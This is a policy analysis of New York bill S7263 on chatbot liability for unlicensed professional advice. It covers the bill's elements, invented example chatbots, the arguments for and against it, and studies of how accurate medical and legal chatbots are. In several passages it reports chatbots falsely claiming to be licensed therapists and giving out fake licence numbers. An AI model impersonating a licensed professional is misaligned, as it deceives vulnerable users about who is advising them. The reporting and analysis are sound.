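If S7263 had passed in this form, a user suing over a chatbot's advice would first have to show that the defendant was a proprietor of a chatbot. This would be easy if the defendant were the clinic that has a chatbot it licenses on its website. The text is less clear than it should be about a company that offers its own model directly to the public.

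Roberts reads the exclusion for developers as exempting "frontier models such as ChatGPT". That is right when a clinic builds its chatbot on a model licensed from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. This reading fits badly when OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public itself. OpenAI then owns and operates the chatbot, and with no separate proprietor, it is hard to see to whom OpenAI would be a "third party". The company could reply that the exclusion covers a kind of business rather than a particular deployment, so a developer that licenses its model to thousands of other firms always qualifies. OpenAI's reading would exempt some of the most widely used chatbots from the law, so a court would probably reject it. The drafters could have prevented the argument by limiting the exclusion to chatbots that a developer licenses to someone else.

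A chatbot may also have several proprietors, since more than one company could "own, operate or deploy" it. Perkins Coie lists model providers, firms that adapt the model, integrators and the business that offers it to users. The bill has no rule for dividing damages among proprietors.

The user would next have to show that the chatbot gave a "substantive" response, information or advice, or took some action. The bill does not define "substantive", which might exclude only empty replies, such as a suggestion to see a doctor. PPC Land explains it as guidance "a reasonable person might act upon", but that test is the outlet's own. If the word means advice with professional content, a chatbot that says "I am a licensed psychologist" and then only offers sympathy might fall outside the bill, although a person who said the same would have committed a crime. The user could argue that the false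 claim is itself substantive information, or that making it is an "action". Either argument might succeed, but a bill with "impersonating" in its title should cover the false claim explicitly.

The user must then convince the court that an unlicensed person who gave the same answer would have committed one of the listed crimes or broken the rules on legal practice. No conviction is required, and because the suit is civil, the standard of proof would presumably be "more likely than not". Older cases on unauthorized practice, such as *Dacey*, which concerned a do-it-yourself probate book, would guide the court, although they involve human advisers.

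The user must also show that the proprietor "permitted" the answer, and the bill leaves more to the courts here than anywhere else. A language model can give an answer even when its operator has told it not to and has tested for it. Roberts asks whether the operator is then liable for every output, or only if it knew of the problem, was negligent or deliberately designed the chatbot to behave that way. Since the bill adds legal fees to the damages for a wilful violation, a violation that is not wilful must also be possible, so "permit" must require something less than intent. Suppose an operator blocks medical diagnoses and its filter fails once in ten thousand conversations. It would lose under strict liability and would probably win if the plaintiff had to prove negligence. If the plaintiff had to prove knowledge, the operator would not be liable until somebody told it about the failures.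 Meta would have had trouble even under that standard, because a therapist character on its platform was still giving out a licence number days after the four senators wrote to it in June 2025.

Finally, the user must prove actual damages and connect them to the violation, but the text does not define that connection. Gonzalez's March statement described a right to damages when a chatbot says it is a doctor "and gives you bad advice", but the text requires neither. It also does not require the user to have believed that the chatbot had a licence. If a chatbot correctly identified an infection and recommended the right drug at the right dose, and the user suffered a rare side effect, the operator might still have to pay, on the theory that the chatbot should not have given the advice at all and that the injury followed from it. A doctor who had done the same would normally have a good defence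 to a malpractice suit, because the treatment was sound. A court could avoid this result by requiring the harm to come from the lack of professional competence that licensing exists to prevent, but it would have to supply that rule itself.

The bill gives the right to sue to "a person" and does not say that this person must have used the chatbot. A parent who gave a child medicine on a chatbot's advice could presumably claim for the cost of a resulting hospital stay. It is also unclear how far the right extends beyond the user.

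### Three chatbots

The following three chatbots are invented examples. Chatbot A is a character on a role-play app that says it is a licensed psychiatrist and tells a user with panic attacks to take a particular drug. Chatbot B is a general assistant that says it is not a doctor, then names the illness that best fits the user's symptoms and states a dose of medicine for it. Chatbot C belongs to a non-profit and helps a tenant answer an eviction petition, the document a landlord files to start the case.

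Chatbot A is the easiest case. Psychiatrists are physicians, so the character has held itself out as able to practise medicine. Recommending a drug for the user's own symptoms also looks like practising medicine. A banner stating that the character is not human would not remove liability. The company might argue that the conversation was fiction, and that an actor who plays a psychiatrist on stage commits no crime. That argument could help with the character's claim to a licence, but much less with the drug recommendation if the user described real symptoms and the character gave advice about them.

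A raises other difficulties. If another user created the character, that user may have "deployed" it and so be a proprietor alongside the company. The company could also argue that it had not permitted the answer because its terms of service forbade medical advice, as Character.AI's did. Many psychiatric drugs require a prescription, and if the user got one from a real doctor, the doctor's decision comes between the chatbot and the injury. The claim is stronger if the user took a relative's leftover tablets, or stopped taking another drug because the character advised it. A user who ignored the advice and came to no harm would have nothing to recover, although a person who had said the same things would have committed a felony.

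Chatbot B has claimed nothing false, but it has named an illness from one person's symptoms and chosen a treatment, which falls within the definition of medicine. Saying that it is not a doctor is no defence to unlicensed practice. The wording of the ban therefore covers B, although Gonzalez's account of the bill does not, because B did not present its advice as a licensed professional's. The operator would probably ask the court to read the ban in light of the title and limit it to impersonation. That argument has some force, but the court would have to add a condition that the ban does not contain.

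B's operator may be worse off than A's in one respect, because the role-play company can say that its characters broke its rules. A general assistant that answers medical questions is usually doing what its operator designed it to do. The operator has therefore plainly "permitted" the answer, and a plaintiff could argue that it did so wilfully and owes legal fees. The user's question also matters, because if the user had asked only for the usual adult dose of a common painkiller, B could have repeated the label on the packet without diagnosing anybody.

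For C, the non-profit is a proprietor because the definition includes any "organization". Suppose the tenant uploads the petition, and the bot asks about repairs and rent receipts, then drafts an answer that raises the lack of heating as a defence. The bot has not appeared in court or called itself a lawyer. Whether it has practised law depends on how a court reads section 478 of the Judiciary Law, which is vague about work done outside the courtroom. Under *Dacey*, the bot resembles the book of forms if it only puts the tenant's own words into the court's standard form, but if it chooses the defences, it is advising a particular person in a particular situation.

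Section 484 specifically addresses drafting court pleadings, but only when someone receives compensation for it. A free service would seem to fall outside the section, although it covers compensation received "directly or indirectly" and a plaintiff might argue that this includes a grant that pays for the bot. It is also unclear whether the bill incorporates section 484 or only section 478, which applies whether or not anyone is paid.

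The Judiciary Law bans corporations from practising law but exempts organisations that serve the poor. That exemption may not protect the non-profit, because S7263 treats the chatbot's advice as if a natural person had given it. Section 478 has a separate exception for law students working under a legal aid organisation in court-approved programmes, but it would not cover a chatbot. If a lawyer checked every draft before the tenant saw it, the bot's role would be closer to a paralegal's and the non-profit's position would be much better.

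Even then, a tenant who lost the case would not automatically have a claim, since tenants can lose because they owe the rent. To recover damages for the lost apartment, the tenant would have to show that they would have kept it with a better answer.

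## March and April 2026: the case for and against the bill

In the weeks after the committee vote, a libertarian magazine, a former housing lawyer, a law professor and two business groups criticised S7263, and Gonzalez issued a statement defending it. Several of the critics agreed with her about chatbots that falsely claim to hold licences, but objected that the bill also restricted chatbots that make no such claim.

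### Impersonation or advice

In her statement of 6 March, Gonzalez presented the bill as protection against "misinformation, scams, and fraud". She cited chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers, and promised that chatbots could still lawfully answer general questions as long as they did not pose as professionals. In a commentary for Bloomberg Government a week later, Oliver Roberts argued that an operator could be liable even if its chatbot openly said it was not a lawyer, if a court later decided that its answer was "substantive" legal advice. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, made the same objection in its 28 April memo in opposition, *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), calling the result "strict liability for honest conduct".

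Roberts and the Business Council read the text correctly on this point, and Gonzalez described a narrower bill than the one she had introduced. Even the New York State Bar Association committee that supported the bill in January took it to be about advice. The committee began with its worry that chatbots can generate "detailed advice of the kind ordinarily dispensed by licensed professionals". Gonzalez could have cited the bill's title to defend her narrower description, but her memo in support was as broad as the text.

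The critics overstated their case too. The Business Council and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents more than 1,200 American technology companies, both quoted the bill as covering responses that "would constitute unauthorized practice", but those words are not in the bill. Its test is whether a person who gave the same answer would have broken particular licensing laws. CTA's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026), dated 16 March, also argues that the bill would stop chatbots from repeating what anyone can find in a public library, but the bill would not prevent this, because repeating a textbook is not practising a profession.

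CTA gave the examples of explaining a lab result, describing how a medicine works and summarising a clause in a lease. How a medicine works and what a blood test measures are textbook material, but telling a user that her own result points to kidney disease is close to diagnosis. Putting a lease clause into plain English is probably safe until the chatbot adds that the tenant can ignore it. An operator would have trouble building a filter that allows the explanations but blocks the diagnosis or legal advice, so CTA had reason to worry about features that are mostly lawful.

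The Business Council's phrase "strict liability" also goes too far, since the bill left open what it meant to "permit" an answer.

There is a case for a wider rule against advice, though Gonzalez's statement did not defend one. Yolin, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, thought the bill was consistent with New York's long-standing licensing policy and would extend it to systems that imitate professional judgment "at scale". A person who diagnoses strangers without a licence commits a felony even if he admits he has none. The admission does not help patients who cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, and neither does a chatbot's statement that it is only a machine.

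The comparison fails in one important respect, because a person barred from practising medicine can go to medical school and sit the examinations, while New York has no licence for which a chatbot could qualify. The rule would therefore still bar chatbots however good their advice became. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good the advice is and on what users would otherwise do.

### Tenants without lawyers

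Sateesh Nori, who spent twenty years as an advocate in New York City Housing Court, argued in a City Limits opinion piece that for many people in New York's civil courts, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. He wrote that more than two million New Yorkers a year go to civil court without a lawyer, usually against an opponent who has one. In his experience, tenants lost their homes because they did not understand the law well enough to use it, even when it favored them. He feared that S7263 would outlaw chatbots that explain the law to them.

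Nori had helped to build Roxanne, a chatbot for tenants whose landlords will not make repairs. Housing Court Answers, a tenants' rights non-profit, launched it in January 2025 with New York University School of Law and the legal software company Josef. It helps tenants document a problem, write to the landlord and complain to the city's housing agency, according to LawNext's *AI-Powered Tool Launches to Help New York Tenants Enforce Their Repair Rights* (2025). The non-profit's hotline gets about 200 calls a day and closes at 5 p.m. The non-profit's director hoped Roxanne would serve people who could not call during the day and free staff for harder cases.

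Nori wrote that the Senate was about to make tools like Roxanne illegal, but the description of Roxanne at its launch suggests otherwise. In *New AI tool guides NYC tenants who need landlords to make repairs*, Young (2025) asked it how to get the heating fixed. It replied with the usual steps: keep a record, tell the landlord, call the city's 311 line, talk to the other tenants and, if all that failed, start a repair case in housing court. It draws its answers from the non-profit's own documents and lists its sources. The director told Young that the answers were "very general" and that "it's not individual advice and it's not legal advice". Under *Dacey*, the 1967 decision that allowed the sale of a do-it-yourself probate book, such general guidance is not the practice of law. The bill would probably have allowed Roxanne, although the letters to landlords come closer to practising law.

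Other uses Nori described would have been at much greater risk. In one, a grandmother in Queens uses a chatbot to draft her response to a housing court petition. In another, a chatbot guides a domestic violence survivor through an application for a protective order. Such help is useful because it deals with one person's facts, and a court might call it legal practice for the same reason. The bill created only civil liability, so Nori was wrong that giving such help would be a crime, but a lawsuit could still close a small charity's project.

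Roberts expected non-profits to shut their tools down, weaken them until they were useless or accept open-ended legal risk, while the rich companies that sell AI to law firms carried on. He thought the burden would fall hardest on people who represent themselves. The law firm Perkins Coie, which was not defending a charity, also expected operators to filter or abandon chatbots that give health or legal information. Lawsuits against a tenants' charity might have been rare, because the bill allowed claims only for actual damages, and for legal fees only if the violation was wilful. But the charity's board would have had to decide what to do with its chatbot before anyone knew how courts would interpret "substantive" or "permit".

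Gonzalez answered that wrong information harms people, including those Nori wanted to help. In the spring of 2024, for example, a tenant lawyer asked New York City's own chatbot whether New Yorkers may withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs, and it answered with an unqualified no. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) includes the reply among other bad answers on housing and work. A tenant without a lawyer is the least likely to notice such a mistake and may keep paying full rent for an apartment without heat.

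S7263 was a poor remedy for this kind of harm. The city would have counted as a proprietor, but the lawyer had asked a general question and got a general answer, which is lawful under *Dacey* even if it is wrong. Gonzalez's 2024 bill, S9381, would have suited the case better because it would have made organisations liable for materially misleading information that cost a user money. Liability under S7263 depended on how closely an answer fitted one person's situation, so the bill could apply to a correct tailored answer but not to a wrong general one.

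Nori said Gonzalez's instincts were right but asked her to amend the bill before a full vote. He wanted it to target deception, covering chatbots that claim to hold a licence, form a lawyer–client relationship without disclosure or fail to identify themselves as AI. He also wanted it to protect non-profit tools with proper disclaimers. These changes would keep help available to tenants but do nothing for those who get bad advice from an honestly labelled chatbot.

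### Protecting the public or the professions

A week after the committee vote, the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would mainly protect professionals from a cheaper competitor. The article, *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, quotes Taylor Barkley of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, who called the bill "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Barkley said that AI improves quality and lowers costs in all the professions the bill lists. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thought the bill was unconstitutional. Frazier compared chatbots with libraries, saying that any source of information can lead to poor outcomes, but nobody would demand that libraries remove their books on law or mental health.

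The library comparison fits general information, which the bill did not restrict, but not a chatbot that reads a user's lease and tells her what to do next. *Dacey* did not protect that kind of tailored advice.

As evidence that the bill's supporters wanted to protect jobs, Reason quoted Gonzalez, Senator Michelle Hinchey (a co-sponsor) and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, the state's trade union federation. The quotations come from a New York State Senate release, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025), about a May 2025 event for a package of AI bills. The release describes the package as protecting workers from their companies' use of AI, holding chatbots accountable and setting guardrails for AI development. Reason quoted only the part about workers. Hinchey was introducing her own bill, which would make certain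 businesses assess AI's effects, when she spoke of AI eliminating "entire job sectors overnight". Cilento thanked the sponsors of S7599, a bill on automated decisions by government agencies.

The New York State AFL-CIO's *Protecting Workers from the Negative Job Impact of Artificial Intelligence* lists the union federation's AI policies, which cover workplace monitoring, layoffs, driverless vehicles and the entertainment industry, but the list does not include S7263. Assembly Member Zaccaro, who sponsored the companion bill in the Assembly, said at the May event that the package was meant to protect communities, "especially the most vulnerable among us", and not to discourage new technology.

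Reason could have found better evidence in Gonzalez's memo in support, which aimed to ensure that professional advice came from humans. On the day of the committee vote, she said in a New York State Senate release about all eleven bills that people "deserve real care from real people". Someone who held that view could oppose a chatbot's advice even if it was accurate and cheap. They might not be trying to protect doctors' incomes, but the effect on a patient who could not afford a doctor would be the same.

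A bill can protect a profession's income even if its sponsors don't intend it to. Roberts thought S7263 could be "a windfall for lawyers" because it would suppress cheaper sources of information. Nori argued that lawyers had used the rules on unauthorized practice for decades to keep out competition, though "not always out of malice". A lawyers' association brought the *Dacey* case.

The charge of protectionism is stronger as a prediction about S7263's effects than as a claim that the professions were behind it. The bill covers podiatrists and land surveyors but not accountants, an unlikely choice if it was designed to protect professionals from AI. The psychologists' association whose complaint to federal regulators inspired the bill had also asked for less than a ban on advice.

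### One rule for many professions

The State Bar committee is the clearest example of a professional group that supported the bill but asked for a narrower version. Its 14 January memo would represent the whole association's position only if the House of Delegates or Executive Committee adopted it, so it would be wrong to report that "the State Bar" backed S7263.

The committee agreed that proprietors should pay for damage when their chatbots do something that would be a crime if a person did it. It had "significant concerns" about what it called the bill's omnibus approach to the professions. It expected operators to be unsure how to comply and courts unsure how to decide cases, and it thought legitimate uses of AI might suffer. It preferred to regulate one profession at a time, and noted that Nevada, Utah and Illinois had started with mental health.

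Gonzalez could have answered that New York already makes unlicensed practice the same crime in all of these professions except law. The definition of practice differs by profession, and S7263 would have adopted those differences, so the bill was less uniform than it looked. That helps a judge applying one definition to one case, but it is little help to the operator of a general assistant, which may get questions about a toothache and a load-bearing wall in the same minute and would have to satisfy a different definition for each.

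The evidence also favoured the committee's approach, because the false licence numbers that reporters and consumer groups collected in 2025 came from chatbots posing as therapists. Limiting the first law to mental health would have dealt with the known problem and given courts some experience before the Legislature added other fields.

However, the committee did not say where law should come in the order. Because it gave priority to constitutional rights, legal advice for criminal defendants could easily have come near the front. Its memo also did not address the objection that Roberts and Nori raised two months later. Even with a shorter list of professions, the ban would still have applied to an honest chatbot that gave tailored advice in a listed profession.

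CTA wanted a different distinction, between general-purpose chatbots and tools built for a regulated field such as healthcare. It argued that the specialized tools must already satisfy the federal health privacy law, the Food and Drug Administration and state medical boards. That may be true of software a hospital buys, but the American Psychological Association had complained that therapist characters on companion apps escaped such oversight. An exemption for tools that are subject to medical regulation could have addressed CTA's concern without exempting those apps, but CTA asked legislators to oppose the bill and proposed no such wording.

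### Who should pay

Gonzalez said that S7263 would hold "AI companies liable when their products harm New Yorkers". But the text excluded developers that license their chatbot technology to a proprietor, so in many cases the proprietor would have been liable instead. Roberts objected that such developers often control a model's design, training, safety layers and core behaviour, while the organisation that deals with the user would be liable.

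Roxanne is a good test of that objection. It runs on a Josef product that uses OpenAI's technology, according to Legal IT Insider's *A2J*. Housing Court Answers offers it to tenants and would clearly have been a proprietor. OpenAI would have had a strong claim to the exclusion. So would Josef, although it promised to monitor the answers and correct problems, which looks a lot like operating the chatbot. If Roxanne's advice had seriously harmed a tenant, Housing Court Answers might have been the only party the tenant could sue under the bill.

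Making the deployer pay has some justification. Housing Court Answers chose the subject, supplied the documents and spent about six months testing the answers with Josef and Nori. It also knows its users far better than OpenAI does. But Young found that Roxanne sometimes answered questions outside its subject, and a charity can do little to correct the underlying model. Perkins Coie advised deployers to settle responsibility with their suppliers by contract. A large hospital might get a supplier to share the risk, but a tenants' charity has much less bargaining power. A rule that assigned responsibility according to control would hold the charity responsible for its documents and the developer for faults in the model, but it would lead to longer arguments about who was at fault for a given answer.

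CTA objected to private lawsuits, arguing that they would cripple companies and that the attorney general could already pursue anyone who used AI to break the law. It said the right to sue came with no "cure period", meaning time to fix a problem before a suit, and required no proof of actual harm. The bill did lack a cure period, but CTA was wrong about proof of harm, since a plaintiff could recover only "actual damages".

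Supporters of private lawsuits see them as a necessary deterrent. StateScoop reported that experts consider data and AI laws weaker without them, and quoted Maine's attorney general, Aaron Frey, on their "significant deterrent effect". Private lawsuits also compensate the victim, which a prosecution may not do. But a suit for damages has to wait until somebody is hurt, while a public enforcer can act on a false claim alone. Yolin thought the bill might do more to expose deployers to litigation than to curb unlicensed conduct, which seems right for false claims that injure nobody.

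### The hypothetical natural person

Roberts's most technical objection concerned legal chatbots. Section 478 of the Judiciary Law applies to "any natural person". S7263 would have left that wording unchanged and had courts decide what would follow if the chatbot were a person. Roberts called this a legal fiction that could not support a workable rule, and wanted the Legislature to write a rule that applied directly to AI.

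Other parts of article 15, which contains section 478, count against this argument. Section 495, in the New York State Senate's *Corporations and voluntary associations not to practice law* (2014), extends the ban on legal practice to corporations. Section 476-a, in Counsel Stack's *Action for unlawful practice of the law*, lets the attorney general sue "any person, partnership, corporation, or association" over unlawful practice. New York has evidently applied the idea of legal practice to non-human defendants.

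Section 495 contains a version of the comparison that Roberts thought unworkable. A passage on companies that serve lawyers bars a corporation from any services that "cannot lawfully be rendered by a person not admitted to practice law". To apply it, a court has to decide what an unlicensed person may do and hold the corporation to the same limit. Courts would have to make the same comparison for a chatbot under S7263.

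The rule for humans is itself unclear, though, and Roberts had a point here. Roberts listed rendering legal services as a separate offence under section 478, but the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Judiciary Law Section 478* mentions such services only when it forbids people to furnish lawyers to render them. The section does not define when advice outside court becomes practice, so a court has to turn to cases such as *Dacey*. Adding the word "chatbot" to section 478 would not help, because a court would have the same trouble with a human defendant. A definition of tailored advice, with examples, would have helped more.

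The case for the bill also depends partly on how courts read Section 495. If a company that offers legal advice through a chatbot is already rendering legal services, New York already forbids it, and for law S7263 would mainly have added the injured user's right to sue. If a court decided that a chatbot's answers are not services rendered by the company, the bill would have closed a gap in the law.

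### Professionals' own use of AI

The Business Council feared that the bill could stop professionals from using AI in their own work. Its examples were a physician whose AI assistant drafts clinical notes and an attorney who uses AI to analyse case law. Neither use looks much like unlicensed practice, because the professional still makes the decisions. Section 495 expressly lets a corporation supply a lawyer with information and clerical services, provided the lawyer keeps full responsibility to the client. But S7263 did not mention professional use, so a hospital's lawyers would have had to infer that it was safe.

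*New York's Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism*, published by the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer, adds the case of companies whose staff use legal AI without a lawyer. A sales team might ask the AI to find the right confidentiality agreement for a customer and check its terms. The article raises the concern that a lawyer would have to join every such task. But section 478 concerns acting for somebody else, and a company preparing its own contracts is acting for itself. The company would also usually be both the chatbot's proprietor and the party that lost money on a bad contract, so it would have nobody else to sue under the bill.

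The Business Council nevertheless put professional use first among the four amendments it requested:

1. An explicit exemption for AI tools that licensed professionals use, or that others use under their direct supervision.
2. A new central prohibition aimed at impersonation, in place of the broader test of unauthorized practice. It would cover a system "affirmatively representing or implying" that it holds a professional licence.
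3. A revised disclaimer clause that separates operators who genuinely disclose that their product is AI from those who use disclaimers to cover actual impersonation. An operator that made the disclosure clearly and never claimed a licence would not be liable.
4. Consideration of a "safe harbor", a guarantee against liability, for AI products that identify themselves as AI, claim no licence and send users to a licensed professional for definitive advice.

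The second requested amendment, which would limit the ban to impersonation, mattered most. With that change, a doctor's note-taking software would not need the first amendment on the list, and a general assistant that didn't pose as a licensed professional would hardly need the third or fourth. If the Legislature kept the ban on advice, the first would still matter, but it would have to define "direct supervision." A hospital could say that its doctors supervise a patient chatbot because they approved its instructions, while a patient might assume that a doctor reads each answer.

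The word "implying" would also have caused disputes. A character called "Trauma therapist" that never mentions a licence might imply one to a frightened teenager but not to an adult who knows the app. The council's wording would still have covered the worst cases from 2025. Character.AI told its users that its characters were fiction, but under the third request that notice would not have protected the company once a character claimed to hold a licence.

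The fourth request would have weakened the bill the most. If a chatbot told a user that it was an AI and advised her to see a doctor, but then recommended a dangerous dose, its operator would owe her nothing under the bill. That result is compatible with Gonzalez's statement of 6 March, in which she spoke of damages when a chatbot says it is a doctor and gives bad advice. But it is hard to reconcile with her memo, in which she wanted the advice to come from a human.

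## What studies show about chatbots' medical and legal advice

Sateesh Nori, the former housing lawyer, defended chatbots as help for people who would otherwise have none, while Gonzalez saw them as a source of misinformation and fraud. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, much more thoroughly for medicine than for law. Most of their results are for models that developers have since replaced.

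### How many people ask

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which draws on anonymised ChatGPT messages, reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users does so in a given week. Fortune (2026) cites an OpenAI blog post with a weekly figure of more than 230 million, which includes questions about wellness. Many of these questions have little to do with S7263. For example, up to 1.9 million messages a week are about health insurance, and explaining a deductible doesn't require a medical licence.

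OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, and presents this as a sign that people turn to ChatGPT when clinics are closed. But the company defines clinic hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., so more than six in ten would fall outside them even if conversations were spread evenly around the clock. Its count of messages from places more than thirty minutes' drive from a general hospital is better evidence of need. In one sample month, people in such parts of New York State sent about 39,000 health messages, the fourth-highest total of any state.

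Independent surveys give lower figures than OpenAI's own, in which three in five adults had used AI for health within three months. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In an earlier poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% had used AI for health information in the past year. SSRS reports that this poll sampled 1,343 adults and that 16% had asked about mental health. The 32% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result, because a question about a whole year should produce a larger share than one about three months. KFF's figure is safer because its sample was nationally representative.

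KFF also asked people why they had used AI for health. Most wanted a quick answer, while 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason and 18% said the same about not having a regular provider. In medicine, Nori's argument about people with nowhere else to go applies to perhaps a fifth of users, though a fifth of a third of American adults is still many millions of people. In October 2025, about two in ten adults told the Pew Research Center that they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85% who got it from health care providers, according to PBS.

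Nori's figure of two million New Yorkers a year in civil court without a lawyer measures the need for legal help, but not how many of them ask a chatbot.

### The Oxford experiment

A chatbot can contain a lot of medical knowledge and still be of little use to its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between chatbots' knowledge and their usefulness in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios about everyday illness. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

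The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever it would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

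| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' own answers were much worse. Fewer than 34.5% of those with a chatbot named a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right next step. About 43% of all answers on this were correct, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was. The models alone chose the right step only 56.3% of the time.

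Many of the problems began with the participant's first message, which left out information the model needed in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Participants supplied more later in only seven of those. When a chatbot mentioned the right condition, it usually mentioned wrong ones too. Only 34% of the conditions that chatbots suggested were correct, and participants did little better when choosing among them. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

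This result gives little support to either side of the argument in Albany. The bill's opponents would have expected access to a chatbot to help the participants, and it didn't. But it didn't lead them to worse decisions about where to seek care than a search engine did. The control group also bears on Nori's claim that the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. British patients had a good public website as an alternative. A tenant facing eviction may have nothing comparable, so the result could understate how useful a chatbot is for legal questions.

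The experiment has limits. The participants were not ill and faced no consequences for choosing badly. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. One reason for doubt was that a model playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. A developer that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could easily miss the difficulty real users have. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers answered the objection about old models by citing studies in which newer ones still had trouble with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency.

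### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, a team at the Mount Sinai health system in New York had tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 60 short patient descriptions and ran each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether relatives had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once.

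The chatbot chose correctly in 93% of cases that needed a doctor within weeks. But in 51.6% of responses to emergencies, it recommended waiting for an appointment within a day or two. It also sent 64.8% of minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily.

The emergency figure, which attracted the most attention, has the weakest basis. It comes from 64 responses to four descriptions of only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognised classic emergencies but could fail when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In one asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but explained it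 away.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test's format had caused part of the result. The Mount Sinai team had made the chatbot answer with a letter from A to D and forbidden it to ask questions, which is not how people use it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, gave the same 60 descriptions to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia.

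The six models underestimated the urgency of the four emergency descriptions in 17% of answers to the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and allowed free-form answers, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when they used the same rewritten messages but required a letter as the answer. All the errors in the free-form answers were recommendations to get care the same day, which is too slow on the study's scale. Many free-form answers also told the patient to check something and go to hospital if it was worse, but this could not be followed up because the test used only one message.

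So 51.6% is not the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But the criticism doesn't show that the chatbots' advice was safe, because an appointment later in the day may be too late for a man who has used his inhaler four times without relief.

### Newer models and real patients

Older chatbots made frequent mistakes when doctors looked for errors in their answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers to 222 questions about primary care. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama 3's as problematic. Between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers were unsafe. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, June 2026) described a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

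Several tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that omitting information is now a more common fault than inventing it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, against physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Of the points they lost on accuracy, 89% were for missing content and 11% for errors. They gave suitably urgent advice on 94.9% of the 413 questions that called for a referral to emergency care.

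AI Overviews also blur Bean and colleagues' comparison, because someone using a search engine today may be reading a model's answer anyway. S7263's definition of a chatbot probably would not have covered an overview, because it is not a conversation. The bill could therefore have made an operator liable for a chatbot's answer but not for the same answer in an overview.

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for the studies behind medical questions. On average, a single answer included 39.2% of the studies in the corresponding review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Wholly invented references were rare, and only Claude produced any. However, finding studies is a researcher's task, and few patients ask chatbots to do it.

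Chatbots could make up for incomplete questions by asking for what is missing. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time. Models that gathered more information gave more accurate answers, and newer models generally did better. All 32 were weakest at weighing one possible diagnosis against another. The test supplied accurate information whenever a model asked, but a real patient may misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

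Two studies by or with Google come closer to real care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a trial at one hospital, where physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The trial had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 adults in the Google Health App to prepare for a doctor's visit with either a plain chatbot or one of two specialised versions. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians found their conversations more thorough and about as safe as those with the plain chatbot. Because everyone used some chatbot, the study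 cannot show whether a chatbot is better than none. Participants in both studies had a doctor available to catch mistakes, unlike the users Nori worried about.

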